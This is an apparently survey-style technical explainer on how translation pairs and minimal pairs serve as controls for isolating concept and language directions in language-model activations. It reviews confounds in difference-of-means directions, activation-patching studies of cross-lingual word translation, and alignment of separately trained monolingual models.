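# Translation pairs as controls for isolating concepts in language model activations

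## What a translation pair holds fixed and what it lets vary

Much interpretability research on language models looks for where a model's activations represent concepts, such as a request being harmful or a review being favourable. A translation pair, two texts in different languages meant to say the same thing, serves as a control in this search. "How do I pick a lock?" and "Comment crocheter une serrure ?" have the same meaning but no words in common, so if a model represents something in the same way for both, wording is a poor explanation of it. Two French questions on unrelated subjects give the opposite comparison, because they share a language but differ in meaning.

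### Directions and the tools for finding them

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it has a vector for each token, called the activation, which is a list of up to several thousand numbers. Most work on concepts uses activations from the residual stream, which the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a shared memory that each layer updates by addition. For example, the activation after layer ten is the token's initial vector plus everything the first ten layers added.

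A concept direction is a direction in the space of these vectors that researchers take to stand for a concept. The usual way to find one is the difference of means. Collect texts that have the concept (positive examples) and texts that lack it (negative examples), run the model on all of them, average the activations within each group, and subtract:

direction = mean of positives − mean of negatives

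*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this subtraction with more elaborate methods and found it among the best at detecting whether a text contains a concept. Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

A probe is trained to extract the same information. It is a simple classifier, generally a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, that learns to tell positive examples from negative ones, and its weights also form a direction. Zhang and colleagues warn that high accuracy shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. For example, Fabien of SaferAI looked for a gender direction in the language model GPT-J and reported that ordinary probing failed to find the one the model used in its predictions.

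To learn what a model uses, one has to change its activations and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of the direction d to an activation h while the model runs, giving h + αd, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the component of h along d, giving h − (h·d)d when d has length one. (Some authors also use "ablation" for setting a whole part of the network to zero.) Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces some of the activations with the saved ones. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activations carried information about the landmark.

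The activations on "The Colosseum is in" represent that the sentence is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it states a location. The other prompt determines which of these a patch can reveal. The Louvre sentence changes the landmark but is still in English. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence to change the language while keeping the landmark.

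### How a confound gets into a direction

A difference of means includes every average difference between the two groups, including unintended ones. If the harmful requests come from a collection that researchers wrote to test safety training, and the harmless ones come from a general set of instructions, the result reflects harmfulness plus whatever else distinguishes the two collections, such as topic, length and phrasing. These other properties are confounds, because they vary together with the concept.

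Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, measured how severe this problem can be. They trained probes as earlier work on malicious prompts had done, with harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another, and got over 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. Then they had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detected harmfulness should have classified these as harmless, but the probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them, depending on the model and the datasets. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions without changing their content, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had largely learned how requests are worded in one kind of dataset.

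Confounds harm steering in the same way. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) sorted the example instructions for ten concepts into five topics and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They computed each concept's direction as its mean minus the average of all the concepts' means. With the lopsided set, the direction's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction brought the score back to 0.583. However, this fix requires knowing what the confound is and having labels for it, so it can't correct a confound that nobody has noticed.

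Datasets that look carefully built can also have confounds. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o mini writes the positive examples in whichever genre (prose, code or mathematics) fits the concept. The model under study writes the negative examples in response to instructions from all three genres. The two groups therefore differ in which model wrote them, and often in genre, as well as in the concept.

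### A model with five terms

Language can be a confound like any other. To see what translation does about it, it helps to write the activation for a text as a sum, where c is the concept value (harmful or harmless) and l the language:

h = baseline + concept effect(c) + language effect(l) + interaction(c, l) + noise

The baseline is what all the texts share. The concept effect is what harmfulness adds in any language, and the language effect is what French adds to any content. The interaction is what harmful French adds beyond those two effects. Noise is everything specific to a single text. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum for words and grammatical classes, where the interaction is what a model represents about *walk* as a verb beyond what it represents about *walk* and about verbs.

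Suppose each activation has only two numbers and, for now, there is no noise and no interaction between harmfulness and language. Harmless English text has the activation (0, 0), harmfulness adds (2, 0), and French adds (0, 3).

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Harmful | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |

If 80% of the harmful examples are French but only 20% of the harmless ones are, the harmful mean is (2, 0.8 × 3) = (2, 2.4) and the harmless mean is (0, 0.6), so the estimated direction is (2, 1.8). Its cosine with the true direction is 2/√(2² + 1.8²), or about 0.74. Steering with this vector pushes the model towards French almost as hard as towards harm. Collecting more examples in the same proportions doesn't reduce the error, which equals the language effect times the difference between the two shares of French, here 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

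In a crossed design, every request appears in both languages, so half of each group is French. The two means become (2, 1.5) and (0, 1.5), and their difference is (2, 0), which is exactly the concept effect. The language effect cancels whatever its size, so we can isolate the concept effect without measuring the language effect first.

Pairing matters because it forces the two groups being compared to have the same make-up. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a common recipe, Contrastive Activation Addition, that subtracts activations pair by pair and then averages the differences. For a fixed set of complete pairs, this gives the same vector as subtracting one group's average from the other's, so how individual items are matched does not affect the result. Balance also matters without translation. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering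 in Language Models* (2026) considers a classification task in which a model's mistakes fall mostly on one answer. The difference between its successes and its failures is then largely a preference for one label. The paper's suggested remedies include balancing the successes and failures by class.

A translation pair can also isolate the language. Subtracting the activation for the English text from the activation for its French translation removes the baseline and the concept effect, because both texts have them. In the toy case, (2, 3) − (2, 0) and (0, 3) − (0, 0) both give (0, 3). The average of this difference over many pairs is the language vector. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Kirtane and Huang, 2026) computes language vectors this way from parallel sets of questions and answers.

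A third use of translation pairs is to average the activations for one meaning across languages, in the hope of isolating that meaning. This reduces the language effect but doesn't remove it. The French harmful request, (2, 3), has a cosine of 0.55 with the concept effect. Averaging it with the English version gives (2, 1.5), which has a cosine of 0.80 but still contains half the French effect. An average over ten languages would contain only a tenth of the French effect, but anything the ten language effects have in common would remain at full strength.

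Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, use such an average for the opposite purpose. They take each language's mean activation over a corpus with the same sentences in every language. Because this mean still mixes the language with the corpus's content, they average the means over all languages, call the result the content vector, and subtract it from each language's mean. In the model above, the baseline and the shared content cancel, and for French this leaves the French effect minus the average language effect. The content vector still contains the average language effect, but this doesn't matter for finding how French differs from other languages.

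The effect of averaging is harder to isolate when a method also does something else. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, described classes from formal vocabularies (such as "Author") in English and translated the descriptions into French and Chinese. They converted the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents an activation as a short list of active features, and measured how well the similarity between two classes correlated with known matches. For short descriptions, the correlation was 0.09 with English alone and 0.39 with the average of English and French. But the procedure also deleted every feature that was active in only one of the two languages, which may account for much of the gain. For longer descriptions, averaging with French raised the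 correlation only from 0.18 to 0.20, while averaging with Chinese raised it to 0.35.

### Measuring the interaction

So far harmfulness has added the same vector in both languages. Suppose instead that harmful French sits at (1, 4). Harmfulness then adds (2, 0) in English and (1, 4) − (0, 3) = (1, 1) in French. Subtract one difference from the other:

(harmful French − harmless French) − (harmful English − harmless English) = (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (−1, 1)

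This difference of differences cancels the baseline, the concept effect and the language effect, leaving only the interaction. If the activations were purely additive, it would be (0, 0). *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) judges steering vectors with a contrast of the same form, which removes a generic effect that the vectors for both frameworks share.

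An interaction also complicates the other estimates. The crossed direction becomes (1.5, 0.5), the average of what harmfulness adds in the two languages, and may not exactly fit either one. The language vector now depends on whether the texts are harmful. A harmless pair gives (0, 3) and a harmful pair gives (−1, 4). Reporting only the average over languages would hide these differences, which is a good reason to report the direction for each language separately.

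With a finite number of texts, noise gives the difference of differences a positive length even when there is no real interaction. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the observations in two, estimate the interaction in each half, and take the dot product of the two estimates. Noise differs between the halves and cancels on average, while a real interaction appears in both.

With this correction, they found an interaction between word and grammatical class in all six pretrained models they examined, and it grew from layer to layer. They also trained small networks on an artificial language with purely additive structure. Although this language had no interaction, networks with a nonlinear layer still showed a tiny but measurable one in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. If this carries over from grammatical class to natural languages, we should expect a small interaction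 in a nonlinear network, and it would be weak evidence that a concept has a different meaning for the model in French.

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) partly answers how large the interaction is across languages. For 15 pairs of related concepts, such as man and woman or fire and water, it compared the vector from one concept to the other across 135 languages in the translation model NLLB-200. The average consistency was 0.82, higher than for matched pairs of unrelated concepts. So the additive model looks like a fair first approximation for basic vocabulary in a system built to translate, but refusal or harmfulness in a chat model could well behave differently.

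### Confounds that translation carries along

Crossing removes the language effect from the concept direction because language no longer varies with the concept. It does nothing about a property that translation preserves. Give the toy activations a third number for request style, and let phrasing a request as a command add (0, 0, 2). Every harmful request is a command ("Write a guide to..."), but only a quarter of the harmless ones are; the rest are questions. Without an interaction, and with every request in both languages, the estimated direction is

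(2, 0, 0.75 × 2) = (2, 0, 1.5)

and its cosine with the true direction is 0.80. Without crossing it would have been (2, 1.8, 1.5), with a cosine of 0.65, so translation has helped. But a command is still a command in French. The imbalance in style is the same in each language, and translating the dataset into thirty more would leave the 1.5 where it is.

Translation preserves topic as well as style, since a request about explosives is about explosives in any language. It can also preserve individual word choices. Wang and colleagues found that their probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". French programmers also speak of killing a process (*tuer un processus*), so a translated test set would contain much the same misleading vocabulary.

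Removing the style term requires balancing style itself, for instance by rewriting the harmless questions as commands. Each further confound needs its own balancing. A full crossing of harm, language and style has eight cells, and adding topic multiplies that number. Language is attractive to balance partly because machine translation makes its cells easy to fill, so there is a risk that researchers will balance language and neglect confounds that take more work.

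### What else changes in translation

Translation also changes texts in unintended ways. If a change affects harmful and harmless texts equally, it becomes part of the language effect. Crossing concept with language then cancels it out of the concept direction, but a language vector will still include it. If the change affects harmful texts more, it becomes part of the interaction between concept and language, and some of it ends up in the concept direction.

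Translation usually changes the number of tokens in a sentence, so there is no obvious way to match a sentence and its translation position by position. Kirtane and Huang average the activations over all the tokens of a text, which puts short and long texts on one scale, and found that this worked better than taking the last token. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies translated words in eight European languages and keeps only those that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. This removes differences in length but presumably favours common words.

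Register shifts because languages force different choices. English has one "you", while a French translator has to pick between the familiar *tu* and the formal *vous*. If the translator uses *tu* for threats and *vous* for polite enquiries, familiarity becomes a confound that the English data did not contain. Connotation shifts less visibly. Spanish *propaganda* can mean ordinary advertising, without the negative connotation of the English word.

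Some translations also contain plain errors. In O'Reilly and colleagues' machine translations, the English verb "writes" becomes the French noun *écritures*, "writings", and one Chinese sentence translates part of "subclass" with the word for a social class. Even Heimersheim and Nanda's Italian prompt, "Il Colosseo è dentro", means "The Colosseum is inside", which an Italian would not continue with the name of a city. Such an error hardly matters in an illustration, but in an experiment the patch would change the sentence's meaning along with its language.

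Finally, the model may process the second language too poorly to represent the translation as having the same meaning. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026), a comparison of basic vocabulary across languages, had to drop Javanese because identical vectors made up 61% of its valid representations. Even a perfect translation is useless as a control if the model doesn't distinguish between words. Marinov and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. In their tests, a simple contrast such as male and female gave a clean separation, but most pairs of languages gave only a partial one, and results were worse for closely related or under-represented languages. They call their translations "approximate counterfactual pairs" and a practical proxy for the ideal experiment, which would change only the language. It makes sense to regard all the pairs in this field this way. In particular,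 a difference of differences can't show whether the model represents a concept differently in Swahili, the translation into Swahili is bad, or the model processes Swahili poorly.

### Minimal pairs within one language

The reverse design keeps the language and changes the meaning by changing as few words as possible. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gives an example in which a glass is on the table and Ali bumps either the lamp or the glass, so one word determines whether the glass breaks. Language, style, topic and length are nearly identical within the pair, so they cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other. This removes the confounds that translation carries over. The changed word doesn't cancel, so a direction computed from many such pairs may reflect either the outcome or the repetition of "glass".

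Fabien's work on GPT-J shows the uses and limits of minimal pairs. It used sentences like "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". Fabien split each activation into a component along a candidate direction and a remainder, then combined the component from the "her" sentence with the remainder from the "his" sentence. If the direction carries all the gender information, the model should now continue as it would after "her". Fabien searched for the direction that made this swap work best, and the swap worked well for gender.

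The argument depends on the two sentences differing only in gender. If they differ in some other way that matters, the swap loses information and the test can fail even for a correct direction. The method did not work well for the American political left and right, perhaps because the data were too few or too noisy, or because the model has no clear direction for that distinction. Fabien later added that the method did much worse on ordinary text in which pronouns and names had been swapped automatically.

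Harmfulness is even harder to isolate, since a request is harmful because of what it asks for. Changing "bomb" to "bread" removes the harm but also changes the subject from weapons to baking, and it's difficult to see how to remove the harm without changing the subject. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues argue in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* that methods that need labels or contrasting prompts generally bias research towards simple concepts that people know how to annotate, such as tense, pronoun use and language.

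Each design can also serve as a check on the other. Fabien's gender direction came from English sentences alone but still worked on French inputs, which is some evidence that it captures more than the English words "her" and "his". But translating the minimal pair into French removes the gender contrast, because French possessives agree with the thing owned. "Her favorite color" and "his favorite color" both become *sa couleur préférée*, so a French test has to mark the owner's gender with some other word.

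## Swapping words between translation prompts

Researchers have used single-word translations to test whether a model has one representation of the concept "book" for *Buch*, *livre* and *libro*, or a separate one for each language. The main method is to patch activations from one translation prompt into another and see which word the model outputs, and in which language.

### English words in the middle layers

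This work grew out of an observation about Llama 2, a family of models from Meta whose training text was about 90% English and only 0.13% Chinese. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) examined these models with the logit lens in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. A model normally converts its activations into a probability for every token in its vocabulary only after the final layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an activation from an earlier layer.

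Wendler and colleagues had the models translate words into Chinese, repeat Chinese words, and fill gaps in Chinese sentences. They chose 139 single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations, so they could read off the probability of either version. When the model translated French *fleur*, for example, "flower" was more probable than 花 in the middle layers, and 花 became more probable only in the last ones. In all three model sizes, the translation and gap-filling tasks typically followed the same pattern. Neither version had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers, then English rose sharply, and Chinese overtook it near the end.

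Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. The model could instead be translating into English and then out of it again. The logit lens is poorly suited to deciding between these interpretations because it can only map an activation to vocabulary tokens, and no token stands for the concept of a flower apart from the words for it. Patching the activation into another prompt is a better test.

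### From German–Italian to French–Chinese

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. Each of their prompts contains five word translations as examples, then a sixth word without its translation. A German-to-Italian prompt might include the line `Deutsch: "Dorf" - Italiano: "villaggio"` and end with `Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "`. The next token should be the start of *libro*. They scored an answer by adding up the probabilities of the first tokens of all the words listed for the concept in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, so both *magasin* and *boutique* count as French for a shop. They also discarded any pair of concepts whose words could begin with the same token.

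In the first experiment, Llama 2 7B processed a source prompt (such as translating BOOK from German to Italian) and a target prompt (such as translating LEMON from French to Chinese). Dumas and colleagues saved the activation at the source prompt's last token, an opening quotation mark, after one of the 32 layers. They then replaced the activation at the target prompt's last token after the same layer with the saved one and let the model finish. They repeated this for each layer with 200 pairs of prompts. The pairs reuse 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts, so the sample is effectively smaller than 200.

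The template stays the same here, while the concept, the input language and the output language all change. The answer can therefore combine either concept with either output language:

| | In Chinese (as in the target prompt) | In Italian (as in the source prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| LEMON (target concept) | 柠檬, for patches at layers 0–11 | *limone*, for patches at layers 12–16 |
| BOOK (source concept) | 书, at no layer | *libro*, for patches at layers 17–31 |

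A patch replaces what the last token has collected from the rest of the prompt so far, but later layers can still collect more from the target prompt. After a patch at layer 14, the model outputs *limone*, the Italian word for "lemon". The copied activation must therefore have specified Italian but not yet the concept of a book, since the model took the concept of a lemon from the French word. By about layer 17, the activation also contains the concept of a book. In this task, Llama 2 determines the output language before the concept.

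The first range could mean that the patch does nothing, or that the activation contains nothing specific to the task. To check, Dumas and colleagues patched from prompts with the same layout but random words in random languages, which leave the model nothing to translate. This didn't reduce accuracy on the target prompt up to layer 11. When they patched from a prompt with no examples, accuracy fell starting at layer 4. Their explanation is that in the early layers the quotation mark only marks where an answer should go.

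### Independent or entangled

Dumas and colleagues considered two explanations for the three ranges. Under the independence hypothesis, the model identifies the output language and the concept LEMON, then finds the Chinese word for it. Under the entanglement hypothesis, the model represents a French-specific lemon rather than a language-independent LEMON, and converts it into Chinese by a routine specific to that pair of languages. In the additive model from the previous section, independence means a large concept effect with little interaction, while entanglement means that interaction accounts for nearly all of the effect. Both hypotheses allow the model to determine the output language before the concept, so the first experiment can't distinguish between them.

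Both also predict that changing the word while keeping the instruction should produce the missing combination, BOOK in Chinese. To test this, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the French word. They overwrote the activation there from a chosen layer onwards, because the concept seems to reach the end of the prompt over several layers. The model then answered 书 with high probability if the patch began by layer 15. When the patch began later, the end of the prompt already contained the concept of lemon.

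This shows that an activation from a German word works inside a French-to-Chinese prompt. But a model that entangles concepts with languages might recognize a German-specific version of BOOK and apply its German-to-Chinese routine. To rule this out, Dumas and colleagues patched in the mean of five activations for the same concept, taken from prompts with five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and five output languages (Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean). Averaging keeps what the five share, so if the model represents concepts independently of language, the mean should still work as BOOK. If the model entangles the two, they argued, the mean would mix language-specific versions of BOOK, no translation routine would fit it, and the probability of 书 should drop.

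Averaging across languages raised the probability. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote, in which each language contributes a slightly faulty version of the concept and the faults cancel out. They also averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words and found no improvement, so the gain doesn't come only from smoothing out the influence of the examples.

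### Definitions and other models

If the mean represents a book, the model should be able to define a book from it as well as name one. Dumas and colleagues tested this with prompts that list words with their definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and end with a word that still lacks one. They replaced the activations on that word with the mean for another concept and let the model write a definition. They then used a separate multilingual network to measure how similar the result was to BabelNet's definitions.

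The patched model's definitions of the source concept scored as well as those it wrote when given the word directly, or slightly better. Means from translation prompts worked about as well as means from definition prompts. This result is useful because a routine for translating single words would not produce a definition, so the entanglement hypothesis would need further routines, such as one for defining German words in English. However, the scoring is rather lenient, since a loose description of the right subject would presumably also count as similar. For definitions in French, all the translation prompts also started from English words, so only the means from definition prompts (in Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish) mix words from different languages.

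The gain from averaging also appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual. The order of events was less distinct in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, where the stage at which the model outputs *limone* was weaker. This suggests that these models compute language and concept in overlapping layers.

### Why else averaging might help

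The finding that averaging helps does not establish that the concept is free of language, for several reasons. One is a design flaw in the main test, which included Chinese among the five input languages although the target prompt required a Chinese answer. A fifth of the mean therefore came from the activation on 书 itself, and the model may have partly copied its answer. The all-German average used as a control did not have this advantage.

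Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) closed this gap in a follow-up, *When Meanings Meet*, by excluding English and both languages of the target prompt from the mean. They patched EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mostly on European languages, with means over as many as 42 language pairs. For most target pairs, the model produced the right word at least as often as when it translated that word without a patch. The mean can therefore work without the Chinese leak, though the leak may have increased the gain in the original test.

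Körner and colleagues also had native speakers read the outputs, and found that some of the gain came from resolving ambiguous words and reducing copying rather than from better translation. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without the patch, the model sometimes answered "avocado" where the dataset expected "attorney". The patch corrected this because the words for a lawyer in the other languages don't also mean a fruit. It also led the model to translate French *tour* as the expected "tower" instead of copying it as "tour".

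Ambiguity would also explain why averaging over German prompts didn't help. German *Schloss* means both "lock" and "castle", and it remains just as ambiguous after five different lists of examples. Adding Spanish *cerradura*, which means only "lock", would remove the ambiguity, but adding Dutch *slot* or Russian *замок* would not, since both have the same two meanings as *Schloss*.

The mean may also do well because it includes languages that the model handles better than German. A fair comparison would set the mean against the best single language. Körner and colleagues came close to this by patching from a prompt in which the model only copies an English word. This was the best source for answers in English early in training, with the mean not far behind, but the mean was as good or better for answers in Chinese and Russian. Averaging therefore seems to have an advantage in some cases,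 but a single language that the model handles well is often nearly as good.

Finally, entanglement doesn't clearly predict that the mean should fail. Suppose that German-book, Dutch-book and the other three vectors are perpendicular and equal in length. Their mean has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each of them. Llama 2 rescales activations before a layer uses them, so each translation routine would receive its own vector at nearly half strength. All the routines would then push the output towards 书, and they might reinforce one another. However, this explanation requires 110 routines for eleven languages, one for each ordered pair, whereas the independence hypothesis requires only eleven ways of putting a concept into words. Independence is much easier to believe for a model trained on so little text in most languages, but the mean test alone doesn't establish it.

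The results suggest that a noun's activation has a large component that the model can use regardless of the noun's language. The activation could also contain some language-specific information that doesn't affect the answer.

The choice of words also favours this result. Dumas and colleagues drew their concepts from a list of 200 "picturable" words in Basic English, a simplified vocabulary of everyday terms. Most languages have a word for a lemon, and speakers broadly agree on what it refers to. Dumas and colleagues mention German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, as the kind of concept they did not test. Körner and colleagues used 398 concepts from a broader list that includes abstract and uncommon terms, but they also tested only nouns. For the rarest words, patching made translation from French and Spanish worse. The result may therefore not extend to something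 like harmfulness, which is a property of whole requests and has no single word to patch from.

### Does language or concept come first?

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, found what looks like the opposite order in factual recall. They studied statements such as "France's capital is", which have a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and a language. In three models, they copied the last token's activation from an English statement into a statement in another language, using only facts that each model got right.

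In one test, both statements were about France, and the activation from the English statement about its capital was copied into the Spanish for "The official language of France is". When the patch was in the middle layers, two of the models, XGLM and EuroLLM 9B, often answered with the capital in Spanish, *París*. The copied activation therefore contained the relation but did not yet specify English. In another test, both statements had the same relation, but the English one was about France and the Spanish one was about Germany. Patches at somewhat later layers produced the German capital in English. By then the activation specified English, but the answer still depended on the subject of the Spanish sentence. The activations in these models therefore specify the relation first, then the language, and then the answer.

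Dumas and colleagues describe this as the reverse of their own finding, but the two studies use different things as the concept. In the translation task, the concept is "book", which determines the answer. In factual recall, it is the relation, which is closer to an instruction and arrives before the language. In both studies, the language arrives before the content of the answer. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the last token first assembles a function for the model to apply. In a translation prompt, that function is "put this into Italian", so it makes sense that the language comes early. In the third model, mT5, which has separate networks for reading the input and writing the output, the relation and the language arrived at about the same layers. The layer 12 result therefore doesn't establish where models in general select the output language.

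Patches at the last token can also carry more than meaning. *Can You Map It to English?* (2025), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes that an English activation that corrects a wrong answer in another language may simply contain the letter of the right option. It uses a control patch to find these cases. For sentence translation, *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) instead compares a patch from the matching item with one from an unrelated item, which can supply the task but not the content. Patching at the word, as in the mean test, largely avoids the problem because the model has not yet reached the point of answering.

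### Changing only the script

Writing a word in another script changes only its appearance and how the model splits it into tokens, while translating it usually also changes its meaning slightly. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) used a change of script for a narrower test of surface form. They patched activations from Hindi-to-Italian prompts into a Malayalam-to-Italian prompt in Gemma 2 9B, with the Hindi words in either their native script or Latin letters.

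The two versions gave nearly the same probability of the source concept at every layer. Their KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical, was below 0.01. Averages over several Indian languages gave the same result. So for this task the model uses both spellings equally well, though the activations themselves could still differ in ways that don't affect an Italian noun.

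Saji and colleagues also applied the logit lens to answers in non-Latin scripts. In all but one of the seven languages, Chinese, the last ten layers sometimes showed pieces of the answer in Latin letters before the model switched to the native script. This was rare for the first token of a word and more common for the last. It complicates the view that the model works in English, because some of the Latin letters in the late layers spell parts of Hindi or Tamil words.

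### When shared concepts appear in training

EuroLLM's developers saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout its training on about 4 trillion tokens. Körner and colleagues ran the mean test on 26 of them, with 256 pairs of concepts, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right. If a model learns each language's words separately and merges them later, patches from English alone should work earlier in training than patches that average over other languages.

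The two kinds of patch improved at nearly the same time during training. Even at early checkpoints, patching in the mean produced the right word about as often as ordinary translation did for most language pairs. Wrong answers were more often close, such as "dress" for "skirt", than completely unrelated. The input language mattered less than in ordinary translation, as expected if the patch bypasses the stage where the model works out what the foreign word means. The output language still mattered, and patching helped most for answers in English, less for Chinese and least for Russian, in line with their shares of the training text.

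Results from two other models suggest that this timing depends on the training data. Apertus 8B, which was trained on text from over 1,800 languages, passed the test at its first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. OLMo-2 7B was trained on an English corpus with some incidental text in other languages. Its results improved during training, and patches from English generally outperformed the mean throughout.

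*Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) later used the test to compare training methods. It scores each model by how often the model translates a patched word correctly, averaged over patches that start at layers 0 to 14. Patches that start at later layers mostly fail, as they did in Llama 2.

### Patching between models that know one language each

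Each of these models uses the same weights for all its languages, which might by itself force the languages to share representations. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) avoided this confound by using Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language. For the nine languages in the main analysis, at most 0.1% of the sampled lines in the non-English training texts were English.

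Separately trained networks have no common coordinates, so the seventeenth number in an English model's activation has no particular relation to the seventeenth in a German model's. Zhou and colleagues therefore used translation pairs to fit a map between the models. If the rows of X are the English model's activations on a set of sentences and those of Y are the German model's activations on the translations, they looked for the matrix W that minimizes

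‖XW − Y‖²

and allowed W only to rotate or reflect the space. Such a map keeps all distances and angles, so it can succeed only if the sentences already have much the same arrangement in both models. On new sentences, the nearest activation to the rotated one belonged to the correct translation 89% of the time, averaged over pairs of languages. Without the rotation, the figure was 0.2%.

Zhou and colleagues next tested whether a rotated activation would work inside the other model. The English model processed "The capital of France is", and the German model processed a sentence about a different country. They rotated the English activation on "France" and used it to replace the German activation on the other country's name, from a chosen layer onwards. They counted a swap as successful if it made "Paris" more likely. With 30 countries, there are 870 such combinations for each language.

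The success rate was 66% to 85% across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. The ceiling, from patching between two sentences in the same model, was 76% to 98%. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English activations scored near 50%, and unrotated English activations scored lower. The rotation was derived from whole sentences, not from country names, so its success here is fairly impressive.

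This criterion is weak because Paris only has to gain some probability, not become the model's answer. The paper's statement that the patch "flips the prediction" is therefore stronger than the score supports. The rates also come from the starting layer that worked best for each language. With a fixed starting layer, the success rate for German capitals was 80%, and rates for other relations varied widely. Patches for book authors succeeded in 47% of cases, compared with 17% for random vectors.

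*Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, an abstract on the same family of models, reports that patches steer predictions in the expected direction even without a fitted map. This is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' finding that unrotated activations do worse than chance. Their result seems more reliable, since there is no obvious reason for separately trained networks to share coordinates, but the two studies used different tests.

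If models that never shared weights arrange meanings in similar ways, much of the similarity probably comes from the languages themselves and the world they describe. In Llama 2, an activation from a German word worked when patched into a French-to-Chinese prompt without any rotation, so the two languages share the directions that represent concepts, at least for everyday nouns, as well as the arrangement of those concepts. Steering across languages depends on these shared directions, because a direction found in English will work on French text only if it represents the same concept there.

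## Isolating language with parallel sentences

If a model represents the meaning of a sentence and its translation along the same directions, subtracting one sentence's activation from the other's should leave the difference between the languages. Researchers first used this idea to remove information about language from a model's activations, and later to control which language a model writes in.

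### Subtracting each language's average

The early work used multilingual BERT (mBERT), a Google model trained to guess missing words in about a hundred languages. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) in effect assumed the additive model with little interaction, so that the language effect is similar for every sentence in a language. Subtracting the average activation over many French sentences from each French activation, a procedure called centring, should then leave the meaning.

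Libovický, Rosa and Fraser ran a larger test in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020). They averaged mBERT's activations over Wikipedia sentences in each of 73 languages. After they subtracted the averages, a linear classifier identified the language of a sentence 85% of the time, down from 96%. They also used cosine similarity to look for each sentence's translation among 3,000 candidates. Subtracting the averages raised the success rate from 78% to 84%, averaged over 30 combinations of languages.

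The 85% accuracy is surprisingly high because, in theory, a linear classifier trained in the usual way gains nothing from activations whose average is exactly the same in every language. For older word vectors that ignore context, centring reduced accuracy from 99.5% to chance. So the averages that Libovický and colleagues subtracted from mBERT's activations probably didn't quite match the averages in the classifier's data.

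Translation pairs worked much better than centring. Libovický and colleagues used at most a few thousand pairs per language to fit a linear map from each language's activations to the English ones, and the success rate rose to 98%. A linear map can stretch and rotate the activations as well as shift them, so this improvement suggests that languages differ by more than a constant vector. However, finding a translation among unrelated sentences is a lenient test, because a few keywords may be enough. When Libovický and colleagues compared English sentences with German machine translations of varying quality, cosine similarity after centring had almost no correlation with quality (0.005), and the map raised the correlation only to 0.16.

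*It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) removed more than one direction per language. It trained classifiers to tell languages apart and projected out the subspace they used, which left the activations less separated by language.

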